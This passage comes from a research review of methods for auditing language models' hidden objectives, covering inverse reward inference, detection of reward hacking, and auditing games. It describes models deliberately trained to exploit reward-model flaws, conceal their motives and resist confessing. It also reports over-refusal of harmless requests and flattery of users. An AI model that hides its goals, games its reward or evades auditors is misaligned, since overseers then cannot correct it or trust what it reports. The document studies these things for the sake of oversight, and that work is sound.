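In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) divide the audit into three stages. They tested it on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, all far smaller than today's leading models. The known reward was the score of a program that detects toxic text, and a second test used a reward model for helpfulness. For each prompt, they collected one response from the model before training and one after.

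The first stage infers a distribution over possible rewards instead of a single one. It turns each response into a list of numbers, φ, taken from the model's internal representation of the text. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights θ. The method assumes that the trained model's response is better with probability

P(after is better) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −α θ·[φ(after) − φ(before)] ) )

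where α is a fixed constant. Starting from a broad distribution for the weights, it gives more probability to weights that favour the trained model's responses. On the toxicity task, the resulting reward picked the trained model's response in 75 per cent of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters, and 77 per cent for one with 8 billion. For helpfulness, it managed about 73 per cent with both.

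The second stage checks how uncertain the inferred reward is. Bou and colleagues process the data in five rounds, each starting from the distribution that the previous round produced. They measure the spread of that distribution by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which fell to −897 after five rounds, compared with −196 for a single-round version. The 1-billion-parameter model represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the variance of a typical weight was about 29 per cent lower with five rounds than with one. This is a more modest change than the dramatic reduction in ambiguity they describe, and accuracy on pairs did not improve.

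Exact Bayesian inference gives the same distribution whether the same data arrive in one batch or in five, so the narrower distribution must come from extra data or from the method's approximation. A narrow distribution also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen numbers, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether the true reward has a different form.

The uncertainty can still help find unusual responses. The researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tried to detect the affected responses. The variance of the inferred reward gave an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, while the toxicity score alone was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data. This is not very surprising, because the variance of a weighted sum grows as the numbers in φ move away from their average.

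The third stage retrains the original model with the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing meaningless fragments. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. This is good evidence that the later rewards captured what the training encouraged. An auditor who did not know the true reward could not make this comparison, but could check whether the retrained model behaves like the one under audit. This stage requires the original model's weights, while the first two require only the paired responses and the internal representations.

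### Detecting reward hacking

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for example by writing longer answers instead of better ones. Beigi and colleagues try to find reward hacking in the recovered reward. They train a neural network to identify the trained model's response among four responses from the original model, and use the network's score as the recovered reward.

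The main tests used Llama-2-7B and five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 in the paper's detailed results, although its introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. New models trained on the recovered rewards behaved almost like the originals. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference.

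A method that trains directly on the paired responses, without recovering a reward, copied the original model slightly better (49.6 per cent compared with 48.1). Copying a model's behaviour therefore doesn't require an explicit reward, but having one is useful because an auditor can analyse it.

To do this, Beigi and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a neural network's activity into features that people can often interpret. They apply it to their own reward network, so they don't need access to the audited model's internals. They then look for features that contribute unusually much to the reward on known examples of hacking. For overly long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats.

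These features distinguished hacked responses from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules such as measuring length. After retraining with a penalty on the suspicious features, the model refused 8.2 per cent of harmless requests, down from 23.4 per cent, and still refused 91 per cent of harmful ones.

The main limitation is that the auditor needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the kind of hacking they want to detect. These examples direct the method's search, even though Beigi and colleagues write that it finds the patterns without anyone specifying them in advance. The method can show which features of a response a known trick relies on, but an auditor who does not suspect the trick would have no examples to give it.

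### Learning from the hardest comparisons

Patel, Bou and colleagues (*Learning from Failures*, 2025) concentrate on pairs of responses that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. They add a second component to the reward, trained only on these pairs. They used four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, 20,000 pairs for each model, and a toxicity detector as the known reward. A separate program converts the responses into numbers, so unlike the Alignment Auditor, this method does not use the audited model's internal representations.

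The table gives results for the largest of the four models. The distance measures how far the inferred scores are from the true ones after removing differences in scale and starting point. It ranges from 0 for identical scores to 2 for opposite ones.

| Method | F1 for detecting toxic text | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures identified with true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
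| Failures identified from the inferred scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

An auditor who doesn't know the answer could use only the last version. It was the best at detecting toxic text, but its scores were further from the true reward than those of standard IRL, although the paper's text states that this version had the smallest distance.

Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter constraints on failures reduce the number of possible rewards. They conclude that the inferred reward can't end up further from the truth, but this does not follow, because the stricter constraints might exclude the true reward. The table shows that the distance can increase.

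A model retrained with the inferred rewards gave toxic responses about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the true reward. A reward can therefore work well for classifying responses and for training, yet be a worse description of the original reward. An auditor who wants to know what a model was trained to pursue should not rely on classification and retraining tests alone.

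### Investigating a hidden objective

The methods described so far look for a reward whose form is chosen in advance. In the exercise in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), investigators could look for an objective of any form. The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models. One was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to hide why it was doing so.

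The model also exploited the other five flaws, although nobody had trained it to do so, and this helped to establish what it was pursuing. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the model's belief that they would earn high scores, so the researchers concluded that it was seeking high scores. A recipe with chocolate in it would not have shown this on its own, because the model might only have learned to add chocolate.

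Four teams that didn't know about the training then investigated the model. Three uncovered the hidden objective by finding documents in the training data that described the flaws. The fourth team had no access to that data and failed. In the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, but a simple search of the training data for text about unwanted AI behaviour worked equally well.

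Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model. A real hidden goal also may not come from a small set of documents that explain it. But the exercise shows how useful training data can be when such documents exist, and an action log contains nothing comparable.

### Black-box questions and access to internals

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some behaviours resemble goals, such as making users emotionally attached or favouring Russia's interests, while others are habits, such as inventing citations. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

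| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically generated texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Many responses whose opening words the tool chose | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

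The three most successful tools don't need access to the model's internals, but they do need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window gives. Their advantage came from an additional model that wrote many varied prompts. Without that model's help, the investigator did no better with the same techniques than with chat alone.

Tools that examine a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They made results slightly worse on models with stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

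The investigator often failed to use the evidence it had, so this doesn't mean that internals contain less information than answers do. In one case, a tool that examined the model's internals pointed to programming competitions, a direct clue that the model cheated on programming tests. The investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. Like the viewers who watched the knot in the rubber band, it had the evidence but lacked the right hypothesis.

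The Petri transcripts are the closest thing in this test to a fixed log. Investigators who read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as those who could only chat with it, and often followed leads from the transcripts instead of exploring. They were better at finding the model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but worse at finding some other behaviours. An auditor with a log could make the same mistake by looking only for goals that the recorded situations suggest.

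Active questioning is especially important for behaviour that depends on who is asking. One of the models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator rarely found this through chat alone. When the investigator used a tool that made the model write the user's part of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic. The investigator then compared its answers to people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model.

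### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to satisfy its users usually behaves like one that tries to get a high score from its grader, because developers design graders to reward what users want. An auditor with access to training could try to distinguish them by teaching a model that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, then observing which it follows. In Anthropic's exercise, documents about invented flaws gave a model false beliefs about what reward models score highly, which suggests that the teaching step is feasible. But the researchers also trained that model to exploit the flaws, so its behaviour does not show whether an ordinary model would follow its grader or its users.

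The maze experiments separated two goals by moving an object. This test would change the model's beliefs instead, so it could also cover goals about other people's wishes. It could reveal more about the model's priorities than a log in which the grader and the users always agree. An auditor with only black-box access could use a prompt to describe a disagreement between the grader and the users. But if the model ignored the grader, the auditor could not tell whether it didn't care about the grader's wishes or didn't believe the description.

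### No direct comparison yet

No published study appears to have run causal discovery and IRL on the same agent logs to see which reveals more about a known goal. Howard's work on drivers combines causal links with estimated rewards, but it assumes the form of the reward and uses the reward to find the links. Wen and Amado combine a causal measure with goal recognition, but the goals come from a list and the causal measure comes from practice runs.

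Any comparison therefore has to rely on separate studies with different data and measures of success. An AUROC for causal links between river gauges cannot be compared directly with a success rate for choosing among four goals. To compare the methods directly, researchers could train agents to pursue known targets, record many steps of their behaviour, and give both methods the same logs without revealing the targets. Some agents should have targets that coincide in ordinary conditions, to test whether each method reports the ambiguity or picks one target with unwarranted confidence.
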